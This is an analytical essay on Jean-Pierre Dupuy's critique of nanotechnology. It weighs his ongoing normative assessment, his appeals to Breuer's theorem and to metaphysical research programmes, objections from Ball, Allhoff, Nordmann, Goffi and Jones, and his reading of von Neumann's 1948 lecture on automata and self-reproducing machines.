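Dupuy thought risk analysis overlooked five kinds of effects: those on power, on people's relation to nature, on their relation to knowledge, on the possibility of ethics, and on the categories people use to distinguish the living from the non-living and both from things they have made. All but the effects on power depend on his account of a science that treats life and mind as machines. He thought the effects on power were what really moved public opinion and explained most of its hostility.

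He had several grievances in mind. A very small number of companies may take over the means of producing and reproducing life. Science and technology dominate populations that mostly have no access to scientific culture. People are angry because they no longer control what they eat. Scientists, too, are humiliated by having to run public relations campaigns for an acceptance they keep failing to secure. Inequality between rich and poor countries grows. New kinds of poverty also appear when a technique gains a monopoly over something people used to do without it. Illich had made this point about cars, arguing that once a city is laid out for them, a person without one is poor in a way nobody was before.

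According to Dupuy, people seldom discuss these conflicts openly because everyone in the debate, including opponents, has some power at stake. He calls the result displacement, a term from psychoanalysis. People who are angry about who owns the seed argue instead about whether the food is safe, and the companies answer with safety data, which doesn't address the anger about ownership.

This is a plausible account of the quarrel over genetically modified crops, but Dupuy supports it with no surveys or interviews. It also fits poorly with his definition of risk, since he says the effects he describes meet none of its three conditions. Growing inequality is plainly negative for most people, and one can count those who fall behind and estimate how likely that is. A risk calculation does, however, leave out the complaint about who decides. Someone may resent having had no say in a technology even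 if it turns out to be safe, and compensation would not address that complaint.

### Ongoing normative assessment

Dupuy and Grinbaum proposed replacing risk analysis with a method based on the fact that a public forecast changes what it forecasts. Suppose 1,000 drivers would use a road if there were no traffic forecast, and one driver stays home for every two cars forecast. If the forecast is 1,000 cars, only 500 drivers use the road, so the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is 667, about 667 drivers use it. This is the only forecast that comes true once drivers have heard it, and mathematicians call it a fixed point. Dupuy and Grinbaum say that anyone who predicts a society's future should look for such points, where people's expectations lead them to produce what they expected.

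Ongoing normative assessment applies this idea to technology. A society should use research, public deliberation "and all other means" to form an image of the future that is good enough to want and credible enough to make people bring it about. These two requirements conflict, because a very attractive future is hard to believe in. The prediction must also come late enough to convince people but early enough that they can still change what it describes.

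The method also applies to futures people want to avoid. Society should always have an image of a future repellent and credible enough to make people prevent it. But a successful warning makes itself false, so in this case there seems to be no fixed point. Dupuy and Grinbaum answer that the catastrophe must keep a "vanishing, but non-zero weight" in the future, and that people must live with it as if it were inevitable. This is the enlightened doomsaying of Dupuy's 2002 book. Dupuy and Grinbaum's example is Sir John Stevens, the head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it did not. They insist that the weight is not a probability, but do not explain how anyone would assign it.

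They call the assessment normative because standards of judgement must change along with the facts. Someone who bets on black when two thirds of the balls in an urn are black has bet correctly, even if a white ball comes out. But people judge a man who drives home drunk and kills a child more harshly than one who drives just as drunk and meets nobody, which philosophers call moral luck. Dupuy and Grinbaum think that humanity is in the driver's position, since later generations will judge its choices by results that nobody can yet see. Assessors must therefore keep revising their norms, and the assessment can never be finished.

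This is very vague as a procedure. Dupuy and Grinbaum call it "a practice, rather than a principle" and address it to everyone from a single scientist to the whole of informed society. They don't name a body to conduct it, or say how anyone would know that an image was credible enough, how to settle a disagreement between two images, or what should happen to a laboratory whose work leads towards the repellent image. Dupuy and Roure in effect conceded this in November 2004, when their sixth recommendation asked for staff and money to work out the criteria.

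The official version is also much more modest. In the French report, each new finding about properties at the nanometre scale is meant to change the assessment without delay and so guide public action. A regulator that keeps up with the science could sensibly do this without any fixed points or inevitable catastrophes, but it would then be doing something close to the risk assessment that Dupuy wanted to get beyond.

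Another weakness of the method's optimistic half is that the promoters were already practising it. The NSF's volume on converging technologies described an attractive future in the hope that funding and enthusiasm would make it real. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful* (2006) illustrates the problem. Drexler had founded the institute to promote and guide the technology that Dupuy thought dangerous. Christine, who signed the post, cheerfully admitted that she had skipped to the conclusions because philosophy made her eyes glaze over. She found "excellent advice" there that closely matched what her organisation was trying to do.

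She read it accurately. She quoted the repellent image as well as the attractive one, welcomed the doubts about precaution, and agreed that the future does not seem real to most people. But if Drexler's Foresight Institute and Dupuy can both endorse the method, it doesn't settle which future to want, which is what they disagreed about. The institute also accepted the method without the theory of time that was supposed to make it coherent, which suggests that the practical advice doesn't need the theory.

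### Can a society observe itself?

Dupuy and Grinbaum cite "Breuer's theorem" in support of part of their argument, though their reference list has no entry for Breuer. According to the theorem, an observer who is part of the system being observed can never have full information about its state. They argue that society is such an observer because society and technology shape each other. They conclude that one can "prove mathematically" that a society cannot know with certainty where technical progress will take it.

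In the 1990s Thomas Breuer, who worked on the philosophy of physics, proved the theorem that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. A measuring device inside a system is only part of it, and the whole system can be in more states than the device can register. At least two states of the system must therefore leave the device in the same condition, so the device cannot distinguish them.

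Applying Breuer's result to society and its technology takes several further steps. The result concerns exact knowledge of the present state, whereas Dupuy and Grinbaum need a conclusion about the future. Useful predictions rarely require such exact knowledge. Astronomers predict eclipses although they are part of the solar system, and a census is approximately accurate although it includes the census-takers. The theorem also rules out only complete information, which risk analysts don't claim to have. They use probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance that a new technology will succeed, because they don't know what will happen.

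It is also unclear what corresponds to the measuring device when the observer is a society, because some of its members study others, and they disagree and correct one another. One could perhaps construct a version of the theorem for this case, but Dupuy and Grinbaum don't attempt it.

They rely on the more familiar point that people react to forecasts about themselves, which the traffic report establishes without any theorem. That is a good reason to keep revising a forecast. They also have a reason to avoid the strong reading of Breuer, because their own method asks a society to work out how it will respond to an image of its future. A society that could know nothing reliable about itself could not do this.

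## Can a technology be judged by the ideas behind it before it exists?

In his 2006 essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, Dupuy admitted that most of the technologies he was criticising did not exist yet. He thought this suited his approach, because the "dream" behind them did exist, and probably had for a long time, so critics could already judge it. Ethicists usually start later. Bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, when, as The New Atlantis pointed out, modern biotechnology had already been advancing for decades and medicine for much longer.

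### The ideas underneath the research

Dupuy took his central term, "metaphysical research programme", from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. It refers to a set of general assumptions about what the world is like, which no experiment can refute but which guide what researchers look for. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false, but he thought every line of research rests on untestable assumptions of this kind. He disagreed with the positivists, philosophers who took science as the model for all knowledge and dismissed metaphysics as a search for answers to unanswerable questions. The classic example of such a programme is atomism, the idea that everything consists of tiny particles. Nobody could test it for some two thousand years, yet it guided people trying to explain heat, pressure and chemical combination.

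Popper was following the French philosopher Émile Meyerson, who wrote in 1927 that people do metaphysics as they breathe, without meaning to and mostly without noticing. Dupuy added that scientists who deny having any metaphysics merely hide it, and that hidden metaphysics is likely to be bad or inconsistent. The philosopher's job is to bring it into the open and then criticise it by argument, since no experiment can do so.

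Stain-resistant cloth and a brain implant have little in common as objects, even if both involve very small parts, but Dupuy thought the four NBIC fields were united by the ambition to take over from nature and become the engineers of evolution. On this view, evolution has only tinkered and can get stuck in dead ends, so people may be tempted to replace it with design. The ambition depends on seeing life and mind as machines that process information.

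A critic can ask whether that ambition is coherent, or whether people should want it, before any prototype exists. But Dupuy also made the factual claim that people working in these fields share the ambition and that it affects what they do. He needed evidence about those people to support that claim.

### How a dream could change the world

Dupuy complained that modern French, copying English, had stopped distinguishing *technique* from *technologie*. A technique, in his usage, is a device or a way of doing something. A technology is the technique together with the discourse (*logos* in Greek) that accompanies it, supports it and depends on it. He wanted ethicists to judge the technology, including what people say and imagine about a device as well as the device itself.

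Dupuy takes his worked example from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who opened *The Human Condition* (1958) with the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The satellite interested her less than the public's relief that humanity had taken its first step towards escaping its prison on earth. Arendt found this extraordinary because, although Christians had called the earth a vale of tears and philosophers had called the body a prison for the soul, nobody had ever thought of the earth as a prison for the body. The feeling had been growing for decades in science fiction, which respectable people ignored. It was new only in appearing on the front page of a respected American newspaper.

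Dupuy concluded that people dream science before they do it, and that their dreams have effects. Dreams lead people to build things that change the human condition. They can also change people directly, whether or not anybody builds anything, which is why Dupuy and Grinbaum said they were mainly interested in the effects of the ideas. For example, someone who comes to think of the earth as a prison has already changed, even if no rocket is ever launched.

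Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, gives a similar case from nanotechnology. Some people already curse their bodies, and their bad luck in being born too early, because they expect later generations to have something better. He mentions Kurzweil's "desperate attempt" to survive until nanotechnology can make him immortal. Nordmann calls the feeling "promethean shame", a term he took from the philosopher Günther Anders, and people feel it even though the nanomachines do not exist.

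Sputnik is weaker evidence that dreams determine what gets built. Arendt shows that the dream of space travel came before the satellite, but not that it caused it. The Soviet government paid for the rocket because it wanted an intercontinental missile, and would probably have done so even if nobody had written stories about space travel. But the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had belonged to a society of rocket enthusiasts in the 1930s, and he lobbied to use the missile to launch a satellite. So the arms race largely explains why the Soviets built the rocket, and the dream helps explain why they used it to launch a satellite. Dupuy does not separate these two causes, although a critic would want to know which one to criticise.

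### Which dreams count?

If dreams matter in themselves, a critic has no reason to consider only the feasible ones. Dupuy used the one label "dreams of reason" for metaphysics, popular novels, figures of speech, and the books of Kurzweil, Drexler and the futurist Damien Broderick. The label comes from a Goya etching whose Spanish title can mean either that monsters appear when reason sleeps or that reason's own dreams produce them, and Dupuy liked the ambiguity.

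Most assessors began by setting aside the science fiction. In a 2004 passage that Dupuy quotes, Britain's Royal Society wrote that it might be forgiven for disregarding most of the contributions to the NSF report, because they had more to do with science fiction than with serious science and technology. This is a sensible use of a regulator's limited time, since a toxicologist can test a nanoparticle but not a proposal to let readers absorb whole books at once.

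Dupuy replied that assessors could not agree on which ideas were fiction. They all rejected Crichton's novel, but they were still arguing about Drexler's replicators, and Drexler himself now seemed to regard the idea that had made him famous as not serious. Dupuy could also have said that the Royal Society was assessing whether the predictions were believable, while he was asking why a government agency had published them. His approach is better for studying what sponsors want, but it doesn't help determine whether the technology could kill anyone, because that depends on what the machines can do.

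Dupuy also looked for the dream in what people's wording unintentionally revealed. After the Israeli team built its transistors on DNA, one of the scientists said they had brought "biology to self-assemble an electronic device". Dupuy objected that molecules self-assemble, but here somebody was making biology self-assemble something else. He thought this wording revealed an ambition to press life's self-organizing properties into human service. One verb in a newspaper quotation is thin evidence for that. The reading also fits badly with his main claim, because somebody who presses life into service wants to command it rather than be surprised by it.

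The French philosopher Jean-Yves Goffi objected more broadly to this method. In *Nanotechnologies, nano-luddisme, néo-luddisme* (2012), he remarked that interpreting dreams has always been hazardous, from the ancient Greek diviner Artemidorus to Freud. He thought Dupuy had attributed to the supporters of convergence the programme of transhumanists such as Max More, which was not officially theirs. Roco and Bainbridge had written that human identity and dignity must be preserved and that control would ultimately belong to people and their society. Goffi argued that this is not a plan to become God, unless one reads it with suspicion as a policy, and that Dupuy risked taking promotional prose literally.

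Dupuy knew about the sentence on dignity and mentions it in a footnote. Sponsors can be insincere. But if Dupuy takes their grand statements to reveal the dream and their cautious ones to disguise it, nothing they could have written would count against his reading. Goffi did concede a good deal to Dupuy. He considered the American plan an exceptionally grandiose technological utopia, and thought its call for wholly new ethical principles made it impossible to present the technologies as neutral tools.

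### Is there anything new to judge?

Dupuy's essay begins with a long quotation from *Nanotechnology in the firing line*, a talk that Philip Ball, a science writer for Nature, gave at the Royal Society (Ball, 2003). Ball thought the discussion of nanotechnology had started from a misunderstanding. At a seminar on the subject earlier that year, he had heard people worry that scientists could now manipulate matter at the atomic scale for the first time. He pointed out that chemists had long been doing this. He said that arguments about what nanotechnology might ultimately achieve were really about the foundations of chemistry, and that the public knew almost no chemistry.

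Ball considered the ethical questions just as familiar. Safety, fairness, military use and openness come up in every field of science, and he thought it would be a serious and possibly dangerous mistake to treat nanotechnology as raising unprecedented ones. He also didn't think nanotechnology was a discipline. People in the field knew that it had no common aim, but funding agencies talked as if it did, and the public naturally assumed from the name that the National Nanotechnology Initiative was about one thing. In Chemistry World, Ball predicted that nanotechnology would become so common and so varied that people would find it odd to have ever grouped it all together.

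The American philosopher Fritz Allhoff made the case more systematically in 2007. He went through the standard issues, including patents, research funding, access for poor countries, toxicity and privacy, and found none that belonged to nanotechnology alone. American regulators had classified a washing machine as a pesticide, for instance, because it used silver nanoparticles to kill bacteria, but this was an awkward case of the usual problem of fitting an old rule to a new product. A tiny surveillance device raises the same conflict between privacy and security as any larger one. Allhoff also thought nanoethics could be no more coherent than nanotechnology itself, whose usual upper limit of 100 nanometres is largely a convention.

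Even Bensaude-Vincent (2010), a philosopher who wanted a deeper nanoethics, agreed in *Opening the Field of Nanoethics* that none of the standard issues was specific to the nanoscale. She also wrote that ethicists were relying on consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and ignoring the rest of moral philosophy.

Dupuy disagreed with Ball on two points. He said that the field did have a unity, in its metaphysics, and that its ethical issues were largely new because the ideas behind them were new. He accepted the point about chemistry. The same reply would also work against Allhoff, whose list mostly covers the effects of products and policies. Someone could settle every item on it without asking whether people should want to redesign life. Ball also accepted that parts of biotechnology raise entirely new moral questions. If nanotechnology converges with biotechnology, it will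 be involved in those questions too, although it will not have created them.

But Dupuy's claim of novelty is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. He says he will cite philosophical works, decades and even centuries old, that foresaw much of what was happening, and that Arendt's 1958 analysis applies perfectly to NBIC convergence. As Allhoff points out, the question of whether people should remake nature also arises for genetic engineering without any nanotechnology. Dupuy's critique depends little on novelty, though, since an old question may still need an answer. Allhoff thought nanotechnology deserved ethical attention for practical reasons, whether or not it raised anything new.

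### When "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) worried that ethicists were paying attention to the wrong things. He criticised both enthusiasts and opponents of human enhancement for starting a sentence with "if we could ever do this" and ending it with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, if medicine could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. That is a fair question, but it soon becomes an accusation that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

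Nordmann took another example from the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at that rate. Nordmann objected that controlling a device by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

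He thought this kind of argument used up ethical concern, which he called "a scarce resource". While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read minds, doctors were already stimulating the brain with implanted electrodes that could alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch, and engineers were building "smart environments" out of radio tags and networked computers. New materials also got little attention, although few inventions of the twentieth century had mattered more than plastics.

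Nordmann's own sense of what was incredible has not held up especially well. By 2023, brain implants let some paralysed people produce more than 60 words a minute, under half the speed of conversation but far beyond five letters. The implants decoded the attempt to speak, so Nordmann was right that nobody was transmitting thoughts. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence was making a big assumption, and likened this to the way creationists shift the burden of proof. Bostrom's remark now looks prudent, and ethicists who took Nordmann's advice about it would have lost nearly twenty years of preparation.

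Even so, Nordmann cites Dupuy with approval and ends up close to his method. He recommends "vision assessment", which asks how believable a promise is, whether it solves a problem people acknowledge, and what it implies about the way they live now. If biomedical researchers treat the cell as a factory whose machinery breaks and needs repair, critics can question that picture today without deciding whether nanorobots will ever do the repairs.

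Dupuy could therefore answer that he, too, was judging a present dream and not a future machine. That answer works as long as he keeps to it, but he sometimes makes predictions as well. In the 2006 essay he writes that the new kind of engineering may "perhaps" one day become the dominant one. Soon afterwards he says that nanotechnologists of the future will face an inevitable temptation, almost a duty, to set off processes they cannot control. The research on genetic algorithms and the long passage from Arendt that he offers in between do not justify the move from possibility to certainty.

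Nordmann helps explain the jump in a later article. People who assess technologies disagree about whether the future is fixed, open or partly constrained by the past, but they generally use "the future" to mean whatever ends up happening. Nordmann says that for Dupuy, the future of nanotechnology is already contained in its *logos*, so a programme to exploit self-organization prefigures the catastrophe. But people often fail to do what they plan, and Nordmann noted that it was not clear that scientists would be able to harness self-organization at all.

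### Dreams, money and laboratory practice

Dupuy's hardest problem is to show that the dream affects what researchers do. Richard Jones, a physicist who worked in nanotechnology and advised a national funding agency, could explain most of the field without the dream. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011), he described nanotechnology as a "socio-political project" that political and cultural forces had largely imposed on scientists. He stressed that this was a personal view and not a systematic study.

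By his account, colloid chemistry, materials science, semiconductor physics and many other fields were well established before anyone called them nanotechnology. Researchers adopted the name when governments began offering money for it. Scientists' values were also changing. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 had encouraged American universities to patent their discoveries, and some biologists were getting rich from companies based on their research. Physicists who might once have tested theories now had a reason to make devices they could patent, and leading journals increasingly carried articles that Jones summed up as "we made a nanowidget". New instruments also played a part, including scanning probe microscopes, which spread partly because they were cheaper and easier to use than electron microscopes.

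Feynman's 1959 talk and Drexler's *Engines of Creation* influenced the development of nanotechnology less than people often assume. Jones cites historical work showing that the talk had little immediate impact and that people came to see it as important only later. Drexler's book contained few details that a laboratory could have turned into a research programme.

Jones still thought the dreams mattered. He considered it a serious mistake to leave Drexler out of the history, since Drexler had made the word "nanotechnology" famous. He also argued that fields with only promises gained credibility by being associated with fields that had products, which gained some glamour in return. In this account, a chemist might promise a new renaissance in a grant application and then carry on studying the same polymers, because dreams attract money but don't necessarily determine which experiments are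 done.

Most of Dupuy's evidence fits this account as well as it fits his own. Lannoo's twenty-five copies of *Engines of Creation* show that Drexler inspired a physicist, but not that anyone in Lannoo's laboratory did a different experiment as a result. To show that, one would need cases in which the ideas and the funding favored different research, such as researchers who kept pursuing an idea after their grants ran out. One could also compare groups with similar budgets and instruments but different ideas about what life is, and see whether they chose different problems.

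The American and European reports allow a larger-scale test of whether such visions steer research, because two groups of experts described quite different purposes for the same technologies within about two years. If the visions mattered, the laboratories funded under each should have come to do different work. Much the same papers from both would mean that the visions had little effect. Dupuy never made this comparison. A full test would also require observing researchers at work, because their habits and equipment may influence what they build more than funding or visions do. Bensaude-Vincent, introducing an article by the philosopher Sacha Loeve, likewise warned that an ethics concerned with futuristic applications overlooks nanotechnology as a practice of design.

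The best candidate for dream-led research in Jones's history is molecular electronics, the attempt to make circuits whose components are single molecules. It went through repeated waves of excitement and disappointment. In 1992 the physicist John Hopfield said it suffered from "an excess of imagination and a deficiency of accomplishment". Around 2000 Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs seemed to have made it work, but it emerged that he had fabricated his data. Meanwhile plastic electronics, a related but less exciting field, was producing things people could buy. Profits cannot explain why researchers persisted with single molecules for so long, although the hope of profits might. Dupuy's argument, however, requires engineers who dream of being surprised by what they make. If a dream kept these researchers going, it was of smaller circuits that would do exactly what their designers intended.

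## Why did Dupuy trace nanotechnology to John von Neumann?

Dupuy's argument depended on engineers who dream of being surprised, and he traced that dream to a lecture on computers and brains by John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design some of the first electronic computers. Von Neumann gave the lecture on 20 September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, California. In his 2006 essay, Dupuy considered it a more accurate origin for nanotechnology than Feynman's talk eleven years later, which is usually credited with starting the field. He also counted the lecture among the founding moments of cognitive science.

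Dupuy traced nanotechnology to von Neumann because he wanted to place it in a tradition in which engineers build something complicated and then find out what it can do. Tracing the field to Feynman, who wanted to arrange atoms as he chose, would have made mastery its goal.

### What a network of neurons can do

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the printed version of the lecture, von Neumann compared computers with nervous systems and called both "automata", meaning systems that run through a sequence of steps by themselves. The ENIAC, one of the largest computers of the day, contained about 20,000 vacuum tubes and weighed 30 tons, yet it could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers at a time. The human nervous system has about ten billion nerve cells. To reason about anything so large, von Neumann treated each element as a black box, assuming that certain inputs produced certain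 outputs and ignoring what happened in between.

The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had already done this for the nerve cell in 1943. Their "formal neuron" has two kinds of input, excitatory and inhibitory. It fires if enough excitatory signals (one or two, depending on the neuron) arrive at the same moment and no inhibitory signal does. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if it needs both signals to fire, and "or" if it needs only one. An inhibitory input lets a neuron compute "but not".

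Suppose an engineer wants a network to ring a bell only for certain patterns of signals. The engineer can list the patterns, build a detector for each one from "and" and "but not" neurons, and connect the detectors to the bell through "or" neurons. McCulloch and Pitts proved more generally that a network of formal neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words.

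Von Neumann thought this proof refuted claims that some precisely described function of the mind was beyond any mechanism. But it left open whether the network would be small enough to fit inside a skull, and whether people could put every kind of behaviour into words.

### When the description is as long as the thing

Von Neumann used vision as an example of something hard to put into words. A triangle with three straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles whose sides are curved or incomplete, and triangles that are only patches of shading. Adding each of these cases lengthens the description and still leaves borderline cases unclear. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another, which von Neumann called visual analogy. He suggested that the simplest complete description of this ability might be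 a wiring diagram of the part of the brain that performs it.

He returned to the point in December 1949, in lectures at the University of Illinois that his colleague Arthur Burks later edited and published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He estimated that the visual part of the brain contained about two billion switching elements. If no description of what these elements do is shorter than the network itself, the McCulloch–Pitts result remains true but stops being useful. An engineer who wanted to build a network for visual analogy would first have to describe its behaviour, which would already require writing out the network.

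Dupuy based his account of the two kinds of engineering on this objection. Top-down design fails for complex systems because nobody can state the desired function without already having the structure, so he concluded that only a bottom-up approach makes sense for them.

Von Neumann was less sure. At the symposium, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in requiring that a problem be put into words. Von Neumann answered that people could quite likely describe everything the nervous system outwardly does, perhaps in ten or twenty years, and then draw a network that did the same. He suspected that this network would be much larger than the brain, and possibly too large for the physical universe. He thus placed the difficulty in finding a network of reasonable size rather than in completing the description. He also said that, despite his doubts, he still believed that understanding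 such complicated automata required a new logical theory. He was hoping for better principles, whereas Dupuy presents him as showing the limits of working from principles.

Von Neumann claimed support from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, but Burks could not identify the theorem. Burks wrote to Gödel, who had never discussed the matter with von Neumann but guessed that he meant Gödel's proof that nobody can define truth for a language within that language. It follows that describing what a mechanism does may take more abstract terms than describing the mechanism. But Gödel added that this implies nothing about the number of symbols needed, and that the description of the behaviour might well be shorter.

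Gödel thought von Neumann had a better case in Alan Turing's universal machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer when given a description of that computer. No procedure can predict everything such a machine will do, so a complete account of its behaviour would have to list every case and would never end. But the universal machine is an extreme case, and Gödel called the extension to finite mechanisms a conjecture.

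### A machine that builds a copy of itself

The last part of the lecture dealt with reproduction. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it needs both a description of the product and the means to follow it. We might therefore expect complexity to decrease whenever one machine makes another. But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and some of their descendants have become much more complicated through evolution. Von Neumann wanted to use a machine that he could specify completely to show how this was possible.

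He imagined the machine floating among an unlimited supply of spare parts, of about a dozen kinds. In talks to a few friends in June 1948 he had described eight of them, including a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a tool that welds parts together and a tool that cuts them apart. The machine has four components:

- **The constructor (A)** reads a description and builds whatever it describes out of the loose parts.
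- **The copier (B)** duplicates any description without acting on it.
- **The controller (C)** has the constructor build the new machine and the copier duplicate the description. It then puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.
- **The description** specifies A, B and C.

The constructor reads the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine. The new machine is identical to the original and can reproduce in the same way.

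The machine has to carry out the instructions in the description to build a new machine, and copy them so that the new machine has its own description and can reproduce in turn. Because the copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them, they need to cover only A, B and C. Without the copier, the description would also have to specify itself, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

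Von Neumann noticed that the description works roughly like a gene, and that copying it corresponds to the duplication of genetic material when cells multiply. He said this more than four years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. He also worked out a simple form of mutation. Suppose the description tells the machine to make an extra product as well as a copy of itself. If that part of the description changes by accident, the machine can still reproduce, but it and its descendants will make something different.

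This machine fits poorly with the role Dupuy gives its inventor. Von Neumann started from the function he wanted, self-reproduction, so in Dupuy's terms he was designing top-down. The constructor also does exactly what its instructions specify.

### The threshold

From this machine von Neumann drew a conjecture about "complication", by which he meant how difficult and involved an object's operations could be, rather than how intricate it looked. He conjectured that an automaton below a certain level of complication can make only simpler automata, while one above that level can make automata as complicated as itself or more so. In the Illinois lectures he guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, and said that above it the building of new automata could become "explosive".

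The self-reproducing machine supports part of this conjecture by showing that a machine can make its equal. The constructor can also build something larger than itself, but only from a longer description, which von Neumann pointed out would have to be as complicated as the product required. The added complexity therefore comes from whoever writes the description, or from a lucky mutation. Von Neumann admitted that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it.

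Dupuy and Grinbaum write that von Neumann supposed this threshold is also the point where an object becomes simpler than the description of its properties. In the Hixon lecture, von Neumann treats the two ideas separately and does not say they share a threshold. At Illinois he called the conjecture about reproduction "quite in harmony" with the results from logic, which is a much looser connection than a shared threshold. A system could in principle pass one threshold without the other. For example, a machine that reproduces might be easy to describe, as von Neumann's is, and a network that recognises faces might be unable to reproduce.

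### A rule that has to be run

A small example shows how a thing can be simpler than an account of what it does. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. Each new row depends on the row above it, as follows:

- If the left-hand neighbour was white, the cell becomes black when it or its right-hand neighbour was black.
- If the left-hand neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right-hand neighbour were both white.

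Starting from one black cell (#), the rule gives these rows:

```
start    . . . . . # . . . . .
step 1   . . . . # # # . . . .
step 2   . . . # # . . # . . .
step 3   . . # # . # # # # . .
step 4   . # # . . # . . . # .
step 5   # # . # # # # . # # #
```

Mathematicians call this Rule 30. The middle column goes black, black, white, black, black, black, and further down it looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the middle cell after a million steps is to work through a million rows. When the physicist Stephen Wolfram offered prizes in 2019 for answers to questions about this column, nobody knew a method that was much faster.

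A person can write a rule in two sentences, understand it completely, and still have to run it to learn what it does. Von Neumann made the same point at Illinois when he said that in complicated parts of logic it is "harder to tell what an object can do than to produce the object". He was relying on Turing's proof that no automaton can predict the behaviour of every other automaton. The proof rules out a single method that works for all automata, but many particular automata are easy to predict.

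Under a slightly different rule, a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black. From a single black cell, this rule also produces an intricate pattern, but one can work out the colour of the middle cell after a million steps without running it. The pattern is symmetrical from left to right, so the middle cell's neighbours always match, and it is white at every step after the start. Someone who had not noticed the symmetry might have thought that running the rule was the only way to find out. For the same reason, the lack of a known shortcut for Rule 30 does not prove that none exists.

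Even Rule 30 is predictable in some respects. The black area spreads by exactly one cell on each side at every step, so after a million steps a cell two million places from the start must still be white. An engineer can therefore guarantee limits on how far the pattern will spread without being able to predict the pattern itself.

### Did von Neumann predict helpless builders?

Dupuy claims that von Neumann prophesied that the builder of automata would soon be as helpless before his creation as people are before complex natural phenomena. Dupuy makes this claim in his article with Grinbaum, his 2006 essay and a 2005 lecture at Innsbruck, and each time he cites his own book, *The Mechanization of the Mind*.

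The Hixon lecture does not contain the prophecy. Von Neumann said there that people were unlikely to build automata much more complex than existing ones without "a very advanced and subtle theory". He saw ignorance as an obstacle to building such machines, whereas the engineers Dupuy describes build them without understanding them. In the discussion, McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for having a blueprint of every machine he dealt with, while a psychiatrist faces "an alien, or enemy's, machine". At Illinois, von Neumann chose to study artificial automata because "we know completely" the things we make. He may have expressed a gloomier view elsewhere, since some of his work on automata survives only in his colleagues' memories of conversations.

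Von Neumann also thought that people could protect a machine against events they had not foreseen. The biologist Paul Weiss doubted this, because a nervous system copes with injuries that nobody could have planned for, and he asked how a designer could provide for them all. Von Neumann replied that a designer needs to foresee only the general kind of trouble, not the details. For example, an engineer can build a circuit that works as long as no resistor is more than 10 per cent off its proper value. The circuit will then keep working through any disturbance that stays within that limit, whatever the cause.

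Von Neumann gave a numerical example of how to get reliable results from unreliable machines. A machine that makes one error in every ten billion operations will make about a hundred errors on a problem that takes a trillion operations, so its answer will be useless. But three such machines can be connected so that they compare results after every operation and all continue with the majority's result. This system fails only if two machines go wrong at the same operation, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the problem is about one in 33 million. He added that no arrangement rules out error completely, and that a machine set to watch another will make errors of its own.

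One passage in the Illinois lectures comes closer to Dupuy's mood. Von Neumann thought that organisms survive their own errors because their parts can act independently and take over from one another in an emergency. He remarked that parts with so much autonomy might also conflict, so that "they are no longer friendly and cooperative". He was speaking of the human nervous system and said that artificial automata showed nothing of the kind. An engineer who copied this way of coping with errors might copy the conflict too, but von Neumann did not develop the thought into a warning.

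The prophecy therefore looks like Dupuy's own inference. It has some basis, because von Neumann thought that people might be unable to describe what a very complex system does in any form simpler than the system itself. That is a reason to expect such systems to be hard to specify and predict. But "helpless" suggests that the builder also cannot stop or limit the system, which does not follow from von Neumann's argument about descriptions. He also did not say that engineers would welcome their ignorance, which is the claim Dupuy most needs.

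Dupuy nevertheless relied heavily on his reading of von Neumann. In his Innsbruck lecture, *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse* (2005), he compared the making of life with the atomic bomb, which he thought any government that possessed it would have used. "If von Neumann is right", he said, some social context will necessarily arise in which the decision to make life from scratch succeeds. But a conjecture about how many parts a machine needs before it can reproduce implies nothing about what societies will decide. Dupuy said in the same lecture that he did not believe in technological determinism.

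### The link to nanotechnology

Dupuy offers little evidence that nanotechnologists got their ideas from von Neumann. At Innsbruck he called scientists who want to make life the heirs of von Neumann's conjecture "whether they know it or not", conceding that many of them may never have read von Neumann. The only personal connection he gives in the 2006 essay is through Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who was in McCulloch's circle at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and much later taught Drexler. But that connects Drexler to McCulloch, whose approach, according to Dupuy, von Neumann had shown to be futile.

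Dupuy's way of writing history helps explain why this did not trouble him. In *Article critique*, Havelange (1995) reviewed the French book on the origins of cognitive science that Dupuy later reworked as *The Mechanization of the Mind*. She noted that he deliberately assumed that ideas have a dynamic of their own, and that he avoided anecdote and the sociology of science. He was interested in misunderstandings and missed possibilities. A historian who works this way can call a lecture the origin of a field because it contains the field's central idea, even if nobody in the field knew of it. This is a reasonable way to show what an idea implies, but it cannot show that the idea influenced what engineers did.

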